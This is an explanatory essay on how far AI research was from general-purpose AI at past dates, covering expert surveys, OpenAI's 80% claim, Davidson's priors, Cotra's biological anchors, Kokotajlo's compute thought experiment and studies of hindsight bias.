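AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, and the 107 usable answers gave a median of only 36 years from 2020. Answers from people with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, while answers from the eight with at least twenty implied 142. Two thirds of those surveyed thought progress was speeding up, which may explain the gap, because newcomers would have worked only during the faster period.

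The straight-line estimate was decades too late for language. Cardie's answer implied that language models would broadly match or exceed most well-educated people at reading and writing around 2093, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that they did so by October 2025.

Cardie's estimate of how far the field had come may still have been right. The extrapolation from it assumed that every later year would add as much progress as an average earlier one. If the distance covered instead doubles every five years, a field that is 5% of the way there needs a little over four doublings, or about 22 years rather than 380. The computing power researchers used was growing exponentially the whole time, so there was never much reason to expect linear progress.

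### OpenAI's 80%

In September 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thought the company had come 80% of the way to AGI. The figure comes from interviews with the company's leaders in Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, which TIME published on August 26. Altman said that OpenAI was not quite there, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI.

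Brockman had used the same 80 percent figure months earlier, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) dates his second day of testimony to May 5. He said the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world" (*Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, 2026), and that society was still working out how to integrate them. At least part of his remaining 20 percent was therefore engineering and adoption rather than research.

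OpenAI launched in December 2015. If it got 80% of the way to AGI in the 128 months to August 2026, the remaining 20% would take 32 months at the same pace, until April 2029. Altman forecast about four months, which would require moving about eight times as fast. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported that the company announced the "AGI era" on September 3, eight days after the TIME interviews.

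The three men may have been measuring different things, or "80%" may just mean "nearly." TMTPost objects that nobody outside OpenAI can check the denominator. Hanson's experts were also guessing, but about a named field over a stated period, so the extrapolation can be checked later.

### Counting failures instead of ideas

Tom Davidson avoided the question of how much research remained. His report *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considers what someone should believe about AI timelines if they know when the search for AGI began and that it has not succeeded, but know almost nothing about how AI works.

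Davidson started from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance is equally likely at the start, then after n years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). The 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 give a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance within the next sixteen years.

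Applied to 1956, the rule gives higher odds of AGI than even the optimists at Dartmouth expected. With no failures yet, it implies an even chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out.

Davidson's generalised rule lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point, using two numbers. The first-trial probability, q, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how firmly the forecaster holds to q as failures pile up. After n failures:

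chance of success next year = v / (v/q + n)

The forecaster starts as if they had already seen v successes in v/q imaginary trials. Each real failure adds one trial and no success. Setting v to 1 and q to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule. In an Epoch AI example with q at 1/100, 100 failures lower the yearly chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

Nearly everything depends on q. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build, with inventions that transformed work, and with famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and usually used 1/300, with v at 1. The calculation for 2036 then goes like this:

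1. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364.
2. The chance of failing again in all of the next sixteen years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379.
3. Each top number after the first cancels the bottom number before it, which leaves 363/379, or 95.8%.
4. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 4%.

The same formula works for the four dates used throughout.

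| End of year | Failures since 1956 | Chance of AGI in the next year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 34 | 1 in 334 | 9.8% |
| 2012 | 56 | 1 in 356 | 3.8% |
| 2017 | 61 | 1 in 361 | 2.4% |
| 2020 | 64 | 1 in 364 | 1.6% |

By this rule, the chance of success within the following year was slightly lower in 2020, when GPT-3 existed, than in 1990, when the best neural language model had a vocabulary of about thirty words. That is a fair conclusion for someone who knows only about the failures, but it is no use for judging how close researchers were, because it leaves out everything they had learned.

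Davidson knew this, and offered the result as a starting point to be adjusted in light of other evidence. He also tried to account for growing effort by counting each fixed percentage increase in total research time, or in the computing power used for the largest system, as a new attempt. Both were growing fast, so a few years contained many attempts. This raised his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% using research time, and to 15% using computing power. After weighting these approaches and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, his overall estimate was about 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

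The framework does show that a long run of failure is weak evidence that success is far away, since 64 years of failure lowered its estimate of the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. People who were sure in 2017 that AGI was centuries away therefore needed some other reason to think so.

Davidson also extended the rule to cases where AGI needs several separate achievements, so the forecaster again has to decide how many are needed. Suppose each achievement has a first-year chance of 1/100. A single one has a 9% chance of arriving within ten years and a 39% chance within 64. If AGI needs three, and they are independent, the chance of having all of them is 0.08% after ten years and 6% after 64.

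### Lists of what models still lack

More recent lists cover what a current model can't do. Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott use a definition of AGI based on ten broad human abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57.

Khoja and Hiscott also graded each gap by the size of the advance needed to close it. The smallest grade is business-as-usual research and engineering. The next is a standard breakthrough, like the first reasoning models of 2024, and the largest is a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer with its initial training on text.

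| Gap in October 2025 | Evidence | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about images | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on a test of spatial reasoning; people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
| Judging whether a filmed event is physically possible | Best models barely beat chance | Business as usual, probably |
| Remembering a space while moving through it | 59.7%, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o; still below people | Business as usual |
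| Making up facts | GPT-5 did so on over 30% of hard factual questions | Business as usual |
| Learning continually from experience | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

This improves on a bare count because it treats some gaps as bigger than others. It also shows how misleading the score of 57 would be as a measure of how much research remains. Continual learning accounts for ten of the 43 missing points, but it is the only gap that Khoja and Hiscott think needs a breakthrough.

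The grades are still opinions, and the one for physical events looks generous. If models barely beat chance, we can learn almost nothing from their scores about how much research it would take to fix the problem. Khoja and Hiscott are optimistic because they think general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028. Linear extrapolation gives a similar date. Scores rose 30 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and at that rate the next 38 points would take until about September 2028.

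An online essay published a month later gave a far more pessimistic list of six items: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, generalising to new situations, and reliability. According to the essay, each was an unsolved problem in basic science, and language models had made no progress on any of them. So in the autumn of 2025, informed people looking at the same models counted either one missing breakthrough or six.

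A year later, some of these items look much weaker. Models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could hardly do that without breaking large tasks into smaller ones. Khoja and Hiscott had found GPT-5 slower than people at some computer tasks, but TMTPost reports that Astra operates desktop software faster than people do. Generalisation has also improved, if ARC-AGI-3 is a fair test of it. Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness, according to TMTPost, which is slightly below the figure Forlini reported but far above the score of OpenAI's previous best model.

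Reliability is still a problem. METR measures the length of tasks that models complete half the time, and few employers would accept that success rate from a person. Leading models still make up facts, though some do so far more often than others. Learning from few examples also remains a problem. A person becomes fluent after perhaps a few hundred million words, while models train on trillions. Whether models understand physical events well enough is in dispute. According to TMTPost, LeCun maintains that language models cannot lead to AGI and that only models of the world can.

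Continual learning is the only item on both lists, and it also still seems to be missing, though engineers have found ways around part of it. Astra got its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott had described such workarounds, which use a long working memory to imitate a lasting one, and thought they would fail over weeks or months. If they are right, the idea is still missing, but if better note-taking turns out to be enough, no new idea was needed and the 2025 count was one too high.

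### "Two key insights away"

All these counts treat ideas as separate units. In an online discussion about how close AGI was, one participant suggested that someone who guessed "two key insights away" in 2010 and says "one key insight away" now might have been right both times. The insight found in between would be the transformer, or whatever made the GPT models possible.

That is consistent, and the measurements give it some support. According to figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the step from the LSTM to an early transformer accounts for about 72% of the improvement from new methods between 2012 and 2023, measured in orders of magnitude.

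Five of the eight ideas in the earlier table first appeared after 2010. They reduce to one, the transformer, only if we count attention as part of it and treat scaling laws, human feedback and reinforcement learning on reasoning as details. But without human feedback GPT-4 would not follow instructions, and without reinforcement learning on reasoning Astra would not reason at length. Predicting text efficiently therefore took one key insight after 2010, while building a useful assistant took at least three.

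The guess is also of little use for predicting how long the research will take. If the transformer was the first of two insights, it came seven years after 2010, and the second is still missing more than nine years later. An estimate of "one away" could be correct even if the last insight takes decades.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argued that nobody has a good sense of how much research human-level AI needs, and that there is good reason to doubt it is only five years away unless progress comes in unusually large lumps. The transformer was a fairly large lump, but most of its benefit emerged gradually as people built bigger models, so researchers in 2017 would not have recognized it as one.

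### The last of ten parts

In another online exchange, one person argued that AGI was probably near by comparing it to a technology that needs ten parts, nine of which people have worked out over the decades. They said it would be silly to call that technology distant just because nobody had made progress on the tenth. The other person replied that the last part might be much harder than the others, or might turn out to be many parts.

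The reply is stronger than it first appears, because the wait for the last part tends to be the longest even when all ten are equally hard. If ten separate teams work at once, one on each part, each with the same steady chance of success and an average wait of ten years, the first success comes after about one year on average. The second takes another 1.1 years, and the third another 1.25. The ninth comes after about 19 years. The remaining team still has an average wait of ten years, so 90% of the parts are done when about a third of the time remains.

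The parts of a real research problem differ in difficulty, which makes counting the missing ones even less reliable. Researchers tend to solve the easy parts first, so the last one left is probably hard.

Two things can instead shorten the wait for the last part. The nine successful teams can join the search for the tenth part, which helps if adding people speeds up the search. Earlier parts can also make the last one easier to find. The person who thought AGI was near argued that before machine learning worked so well, researchers might have needed a complete theory of thought to write an intelligent program by hand, but now a small change to how a transformer learns might be enough. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, the last of the eight ideas to arrive, became easier in this way, because an old technique started to work once the other parts were in place.

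## Can the remaining research be estimated as missing computing power?

A count of ideas gives the transformer and a better learning-rate schedule one point each. Computing power offers a common unit. Suppose a team could have built general-purpose AI with the methods of some past date, given an absurdly large computer. The missing research is then whatever would have cut the computing requirement to something people could afford:

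gap = log₁₀ (compute needed with the methods of the date ÷ compute affordable at the date)

The result is expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For 2020, the best-known estimate of the compute needed has a midpoint of about 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³, so the gap was a factor of about 300 billion, or 11.5 orders of magnitude.

The gap shrinks if "affordable" means what a rich government could have bought. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, an optimistic price for 2020, $30 billion would have paid for 3 × 10²⁷ operations and left a gap of 7.5 orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude reflected a lack of money or of willingness to spend it. Faster chips also narrow the gap over time, so the gap is an upper limit on what research had to contribute, and the true share could be much smaller.

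### Comparisons with brains and evolution

The amount of compute needed for human-level AI is unknown, so forecasters have long estimated it from biology. In 1988 Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a working brain. She was forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%.

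Her main formula is:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model did well. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of such stretches of experience the model needs. Cotra used it to estimate what it would take to train a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person:

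1. The model is larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per second.
2. People need hours to learn a game well, so the horizon is one hour, or 3,600 seconds.
3. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰, practice sessions.
4. Multiplying these together gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost $200 million.

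(Cotra's written calculation has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters belongs, but her answer is the right one for 3 billion.)

For transformative AI she used six comparisons, and gave each a probability of being the right one:

| Comparison | Assumption | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain does in 32 years | 10²⁸ | 5% |
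| Neural network, short horizon | Roughly brain-sized; results within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Results after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Results after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
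| None of these | More than evolution | none | 10% |

The evolution figure comes from multiplying 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations a second, assuming that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode worm. According to Epoch AI, the individual estimates run from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the work but questions whether it should make anyone much less uncertain, which seems fair given that the estimates span 28 orders of magnitude.

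Comparisons with the brain are awkward to use for earlier dates. The brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second whatever the year, so the same calculation gives the same answer for 1990 and 2020 unless somebody adjusts it for the poorer methods of 1990. For 2020, Cotra assumed, largely by judgement, that a model would need ten times as many operations per second as a brain. It is hard to see how anyone would choose the equivalent factor for 1990.

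Her "2020 methods" also include some research that nobody had published in 2020. She allows researchers two to five years to work out how to use the enormous computer, and in that time a team might well have found reinforcement learning on reasoning. Tom Davidson's later framework for Open Philanthropy makes a similar allowance.

Cotra ruled out estimates below 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft program AlphaStar, used about 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if so little computing power were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. But this assumes that companies knew which large model to build, and in 2020 most of them did not.

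To turn the compute requirement into a date, she assumed that better methods would halve it every two to three years. Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet implied a halving time of 16 months, but she expected slower progress on a harder and vaguer task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes her admitting that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." The model also assumed cheaper chips and growing budgets, and it gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2052.

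### A trillion times more compute

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021; "OOM" is short for order of magnitude), Daniel Kokotajlo asks what researchers could have built by the end of 2020 if every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match. A project that used 10²³ operations in reality could have used 10³⁵. That is roughly Cotra's midpoint, so anyone who accepts her numbers should think transformative AI about as likely as not in this scenario.

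Kokotajlo sketched five projects:

- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained on 30,000 video games, then on the whole internet.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that breaks tasks into parts, uses software tools and hands work to copies of itself. An evolutionary search picks the best arrangements of copies.
- Crystal Nights repeats evolution in a virtual world, with enough shortcuts to make it a million times cheaper than the original.
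- Skunkworks designs machines by simulating thousands of variations in great detail.
- Neuromorph starts from a rough copy of a scanned brain and tries 10 billion variations, running each for a simulated year.

He put the chance that this would lead to something transformative at 90%, or 99% if he ignored other people's opinions. He thought even someone who said 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, ten years earlier than Cotra did.

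One reviewer complained that the sketches list what goes into each project but don't describe what would come out. For example, researchers could have tried a small version of the Amp search with GPT-3, but nobody had shown what it would achieve. A reader from the aerospace industry pointed out that engineering simulations often lack experimental data that a faster computer doesn't supply, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity.

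The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why, if Neuromorph would work, nobody had done the same for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A comparable search would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or $3 worth of computing. Kokotajlo replied that a worm's genes may specify each neuron individually, which would make worms unusually hard to copy, and that researchers had been aiming for accuracy when something that merely worked would do. Shah still expected a long list of unsettled details, such as how to connect the neurons, and thought a search through all the possibilities would use up even this budget. Working out such details is what "remaining research" means. Kokotajlo later lowered his answer to 80%.

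Amp(GPT-7) comes closest to what developers later built. Language models that split up tasks, use tools and direct other copies are ordinary products in 2026, and developers built them with roughly ten million times less compute than he imagined. However, they relied on reinforcement learning rather than on evolving committees of models.

### The training runs of 2026

Astra's training compute can be roughly estimated in two ways. At the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, the 100,000 GPUs used to train it would do 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, and newer chips are faster. Starting from GPT-3's training compute, six years of growth at 3.6-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten takes from Epoch AI's data, gives 6.5 × 10²⁶, which is close enough to the first estimate to use.

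The amount of compute that the methods of 2020 would have needed to match later results depends on how much the methods have improved since.

| Assumed gain from methods since 2020 | Equivalent compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 |
| Tenfold | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 7.2 |
| Threefold a year, or about 730-fold | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 5.3 |

The tenfold figure is a generous reading of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on changes since the transformer. The threefold yearly rate comes from Alexander's review, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to it.

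If Astra counts as general-purpose AI, these figures are upper limits on what the methods of 2020 required, and a requirement of 10³⁵ was five to eight orders of magnitude too high. If it doesn't count, the figures are lower limits, and 10³⁵ may still be right. Developers would reach the equivalent of 10³⁵ around 2031 if bigger runs and better methods together multiplied effective compute 10.7-fold a year.

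GPT-6.2 Astra falls well short of Cotra's standard, since the world economy is not growing at anything like 30% a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. It is easier to argue that Astra meets Legg's lower standard, which is doing the things people can typically do.

Two verdicts on Cotra's report conflict, and which one is right depends on when general-purpose AI arrives. Alexander thinks she got most of it right, but that one bad input made her date about twenty years too late. She assumed methods improved by 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* answers that the compute requirement was the hard part, and that she got it seriously wrong. Alexander's explanation works if general-purpose AI arrives around 2030.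 If it arrived with Astra, correcting the rate of progress still leaves an error of five orders of magnitude, and the second verdict is right.

The video-game estimate, by contrast, was too low. Astra was the first OpenAI model to do well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and it took perhaps thirty times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations Cotra had calculated. The comparison is loose because Astra wasn't trained as she described, but a thirtyfold error is small by the standards of this subject.

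Taking Astra as the end point also allows a rough calculation for earlier dates. For 2012, the table uses the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, and for 2017 and 2020 it uses the tenfold gain.

| End of year | Compute needed with methods of the time (FLOP) | Compute used in a leading project | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Part of the gap due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 10³² | 4 × 10¹⁷ (AlexNet) | 14.6 | 5.4 |
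| 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ (transformer paper) | 8.2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 6.5 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 4.3 | 1 |

By these figures, most of the distance was a shortage of computing power, even in 2012. But the 2012 row is unreliable because it extrapolates fifteen orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. All three rows also leave out training on human feedback and reinforcement learning on reasoning, so the last column is too low.

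### How forecasters changed their minds

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. According to Epoch AI, she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative" and become more confident that larger models would meet it. One comment on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave another reason to expect that less computing power would be needed. An animal can't easily double the experience it learns from, because it would have to live twice as long, whereas a developer can add more text. With that extra text, a model much smaller than a brain might do as well. At twenty tokens per parameter, a training run the size of Astra's would suit a model with about 2 trillion parameters, less than a hundredth of Cotra's central guess.

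Estimates of the requirement fell too. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one forecaster put it at about 10³² operations with the methods of 2023, give or take three orders of magnitude. That is a thousand times less than Cotra's midpoint for 2020. Threefold progress each year would explain a factor of 27 over three years, so most of the difference came from the forecasters' differing opinions.

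Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that she had meant the report as a "somewhat conservative argument" about a brute-force way of training AI. Holden Karnofsky defends it on similar grounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. An upper limit is reasonable to want, but one that may be 100,000 times too high is little help in estimating how much research was left.

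Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, has published his guesses about the balance between computing and ideas. In 2015 he expected progress toward AGI to come half from compute and half from better algorithms. By August 2020 he had moved to 65% compute, and by 2024 to 80%. His forecasts changed less than this suggests:

| Chance of AGI | 2020 forecast | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2028 |
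| 50% | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan left the later dates unchanged because scaling might still stall, and new ideas would then take a long time. He said he had been right that something important was happening at scale but wrong about how many ideas people would need to exploit it. In 2020 he had thought it would be very hard to make a text predictor do what people intended. Further training on examples of instructions and good answers proved to be enough, and it made a model with 1.5 billion parameters more useful than an untuned one with 175 billion. Irpan counts this among the reasons to believe in scale, but it is at least as good an example of how a new method that needs little computing power can substitute for making a model more than a hundred times larger.

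Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project dropped the comparison with brains. Their AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that models can complete and uses it to estimate the compute required. It also allows for AI speeding up AI research. The model forecast full automation of coding around 2032, three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Most of the change to a later date came from revisions to the model, and little came from new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo still thought that continual learning and learning from little data might be obstacles, and he didn't know how much progress researchers had made on either.

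Evidence from 2026 then moved many people back toward earlier dates. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. These forecasts covered test scores and revenue over a short period, so they are only indirect evidence about how much research remained in 2020.

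Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, about a decade later than Patel's forecast, although both had access to the same models. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

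### Ideas that compute may not replace

Dividing one amount of compute by another assumes that some amount would have been enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report partly on this point. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a change of approach too large to treat as a gain in efficiency, like the change that let people build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900. The Google translator of 2017 is a smaller example, because no amount of compute alone would have turned it into an assistant. If LSTMs stop improving beyond some size, no amount of compute would have been enough for the methods of 2012 either.

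Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* says that the argument never depended on modern neural networks and leaves room for new approaches. It falls back on evolution, a process with no understanding that still produced people. On this view, computing power and understanding can substitute for each other, so someone with no understanding could repeat evolution's search given enough computing power. Cotra gave a 90% chance that the computation done by evolution, or less, would be enough.

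That reply is good but incomplete, because she also assumed that researchers would have the right data and environments. Someone would have to build a virtual world in which intelligence is an advantage and decide what to select for, and both are research problems.

The reply is also too generous to be useful in hindsight. Researchers were publishing evolutionary algorithms long before 1990, so one could say that the methods of 1990 were already sufficient, given 10⁴¹ operations. The 1990 supercomputer in the earlier example would have needed about 3 × 10²⁴ years to perform them. The same could be said of the methods of 2012 and 2020, so the gap between the computing power required and the amount available shrinks only because computers got faster, regardless of what researchers learned about AI in those thirty years.

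A hindsight claim depends on whether the ordinary training methods of the date would have worked at a larger scale. For 2020, the evidence so far favors Cotra. In February 2026 Alexander found only one real break in the trends since her report, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and did not think it amounted to the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. But if continual learning requires a new idea and not just a larger model, even 10³⁵ operations would not have been enough in 2020.

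## Why do old designs look sufficient once the answer is known?

More people say now than said at the time that the methods of 2017 or 2020 needed little more than bigger computers to produce general-purpose AI, and the difference is large. This is partly because developers have since learned from large experiments that nobody had run in 2020. Hindsight bias, which psychologists have measured in other settings, also plays a part.

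### One war with four endings

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, Baruch Fischhoff describes giving students in Israel 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know. One was about the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. It said that the Gurkhas were few but brave, the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, and British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats.

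One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, but each group got a different one, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

| Outcome | Estimate from students who read no outcome | Estimate from students who read this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
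| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff gave students the same facts about an event but told them different outcomes, and whichever outcome they read seemed to follow from those facts. He ran the experiment six times, using four events. Reading that an outcome had happened raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Its odds roughly doubled, and the increase was largest for unlikely outcomes.

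The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.78, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. People reading about Elman's 1990 network today naturally notice its next-word prediction more than its thirty-word vocabulary, because they know what next-word prediction led to.

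Fischhoff then asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. Another 94 students, who knew the outcome, had to guess how students who didn't know it had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. This second task is the closest to a hindsight assessment of AI, because both involve judging what other people could have known.

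People misremember their own forecasts in the same way. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed hadn't happened.

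Some of this change could be reasonable. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may rightly conclude that mountains matter more in war than they had thought. Similarly, the success of GPT-3's successors is good evidence that scaling works. But it is a mistake to assume that people in 2017 had that evidence.

The original result has mostly held up. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists a successful 2021 replication with 890 participants and two failures, which appear to be versions of one Brazilian study. The 2021 team also repeated a 1977 experiment on how predictable scientific results seem and found a somewhat smaller effect, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes in a blog post, found no support for the idea that scientists who register their plans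 in advance are less prone to hindsight bias, and concluded that researchers had overestimated how general the bias is. These findings don't justify assuming that every hindsight claim about AI is exaggerated by some standard amount.

### Mock jurors and a marked baseball

Patent courts face nearly the same problem as people judging old AI research, because they must decide whether an invention was obvious before anyone had made it. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the law professor Gregory Mandel tested how well mock jurors could do this. The jurors all read about an inventor's problem and the existing products, and some also read a sentence that gave the solution.

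*A Nonobvious Comparison*, in which Mandel combines two studies, reports that jurors were more likely to think a solution was obvious if they knew what it was. In one case, the inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without a personal instructor, and the solution was a ball with finger positions marked on it. Of the jurors who did not know this, 34% thought a solution was obvious, compared with 71% of those who did. In the other case, the problem was how to give a fishing lure a salty taste, and the solution was to put salt in the plastic. Knowing this raised the share from 23% to 54%.

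In the second baseball study, some jurors also read a hint that earlier documents had suggested combining the existing ideas. The patent lawyer Peter Zura reports in *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) that the hint raised the share who called a solution obvious from 42% to 49% among jurors who did not know the answer. Among jurors who had the hint and knew the answer, the share was 85%. Learning the answer therefore made far more difference than the hint did.

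Mandel gave some jurors instructions, adapted from ones that courts use, that described hindsight bias and told them to avoid it, but the instructions had no significant effect. The legal tests for obviousness that Mandel examined in *Patently Non-Obvious II* had no significant effect either. Zura notes in *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) that jurors who knew the solution and called it obvious were also more confident than jurors who did not know it.

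*Determining Liability in Hindsight*, by Kamin and Rachlinski, found the same effect in an experiment on negligence. Three quarters of the people who judged beforehand whether a city should take precautions against a flood thought a flood too unlikely to justify them. A majority of those who knew that the flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to reduce the bias failed.

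Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. In one experiment, mock jurors did show significantly less bias when they were warned before receiving the evidence instead of after. That approach can't help us judge how close researchers were in 2017, because everyone who might make that judgment already knows about the transformer.

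These results allow a rough correction for hindsight. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks there was a 60% chance that a good team at the end of 2017 would have seen how to combine the transformer with text prediction. In Fischhoff's results, knowing the answer doubled the odds on average, and correcting for that would lower the estimate to 43%. In the baseball case, it multiplied the odds nearly fivefold, and the same correction would lower the estimate to 24%. Nobody has measured the right factor for AI researchers, so these numbers only show how much the correction could matter.

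### Showing the failures too

Lunney and Johnson (2012), in *Not So Obvious After All*, doubt that Mandel measured a bias. Jurors who didn't know the answer had to say whether "a solution" was obvious, while those who knew it had the easier task of judging one particular solution. The jurors also had only about a page of information, so those who knew the answer may have relied on it to make up for what they didn't understand. A bias is a departure from the truth, and nobody knows whether these inventions were in fact obvious. In each of the two real court cases behind the experiments, two judges thought the invention obvious and two did not, so the jurors who lacked the answer may have been further from the truth than those who had it.

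Lunney and Johnson ran their own test, on the design of a cheap toothbrush that cleans as well as floss and an ultrasonic brush. A solution seemed obvious to 48% of students who hadn't seen the answer, compared with 70% of those who had. A third group saw the real design alongside three that nobody had ever developed, without being told which was real, and only 38% thought the real one was obvious.

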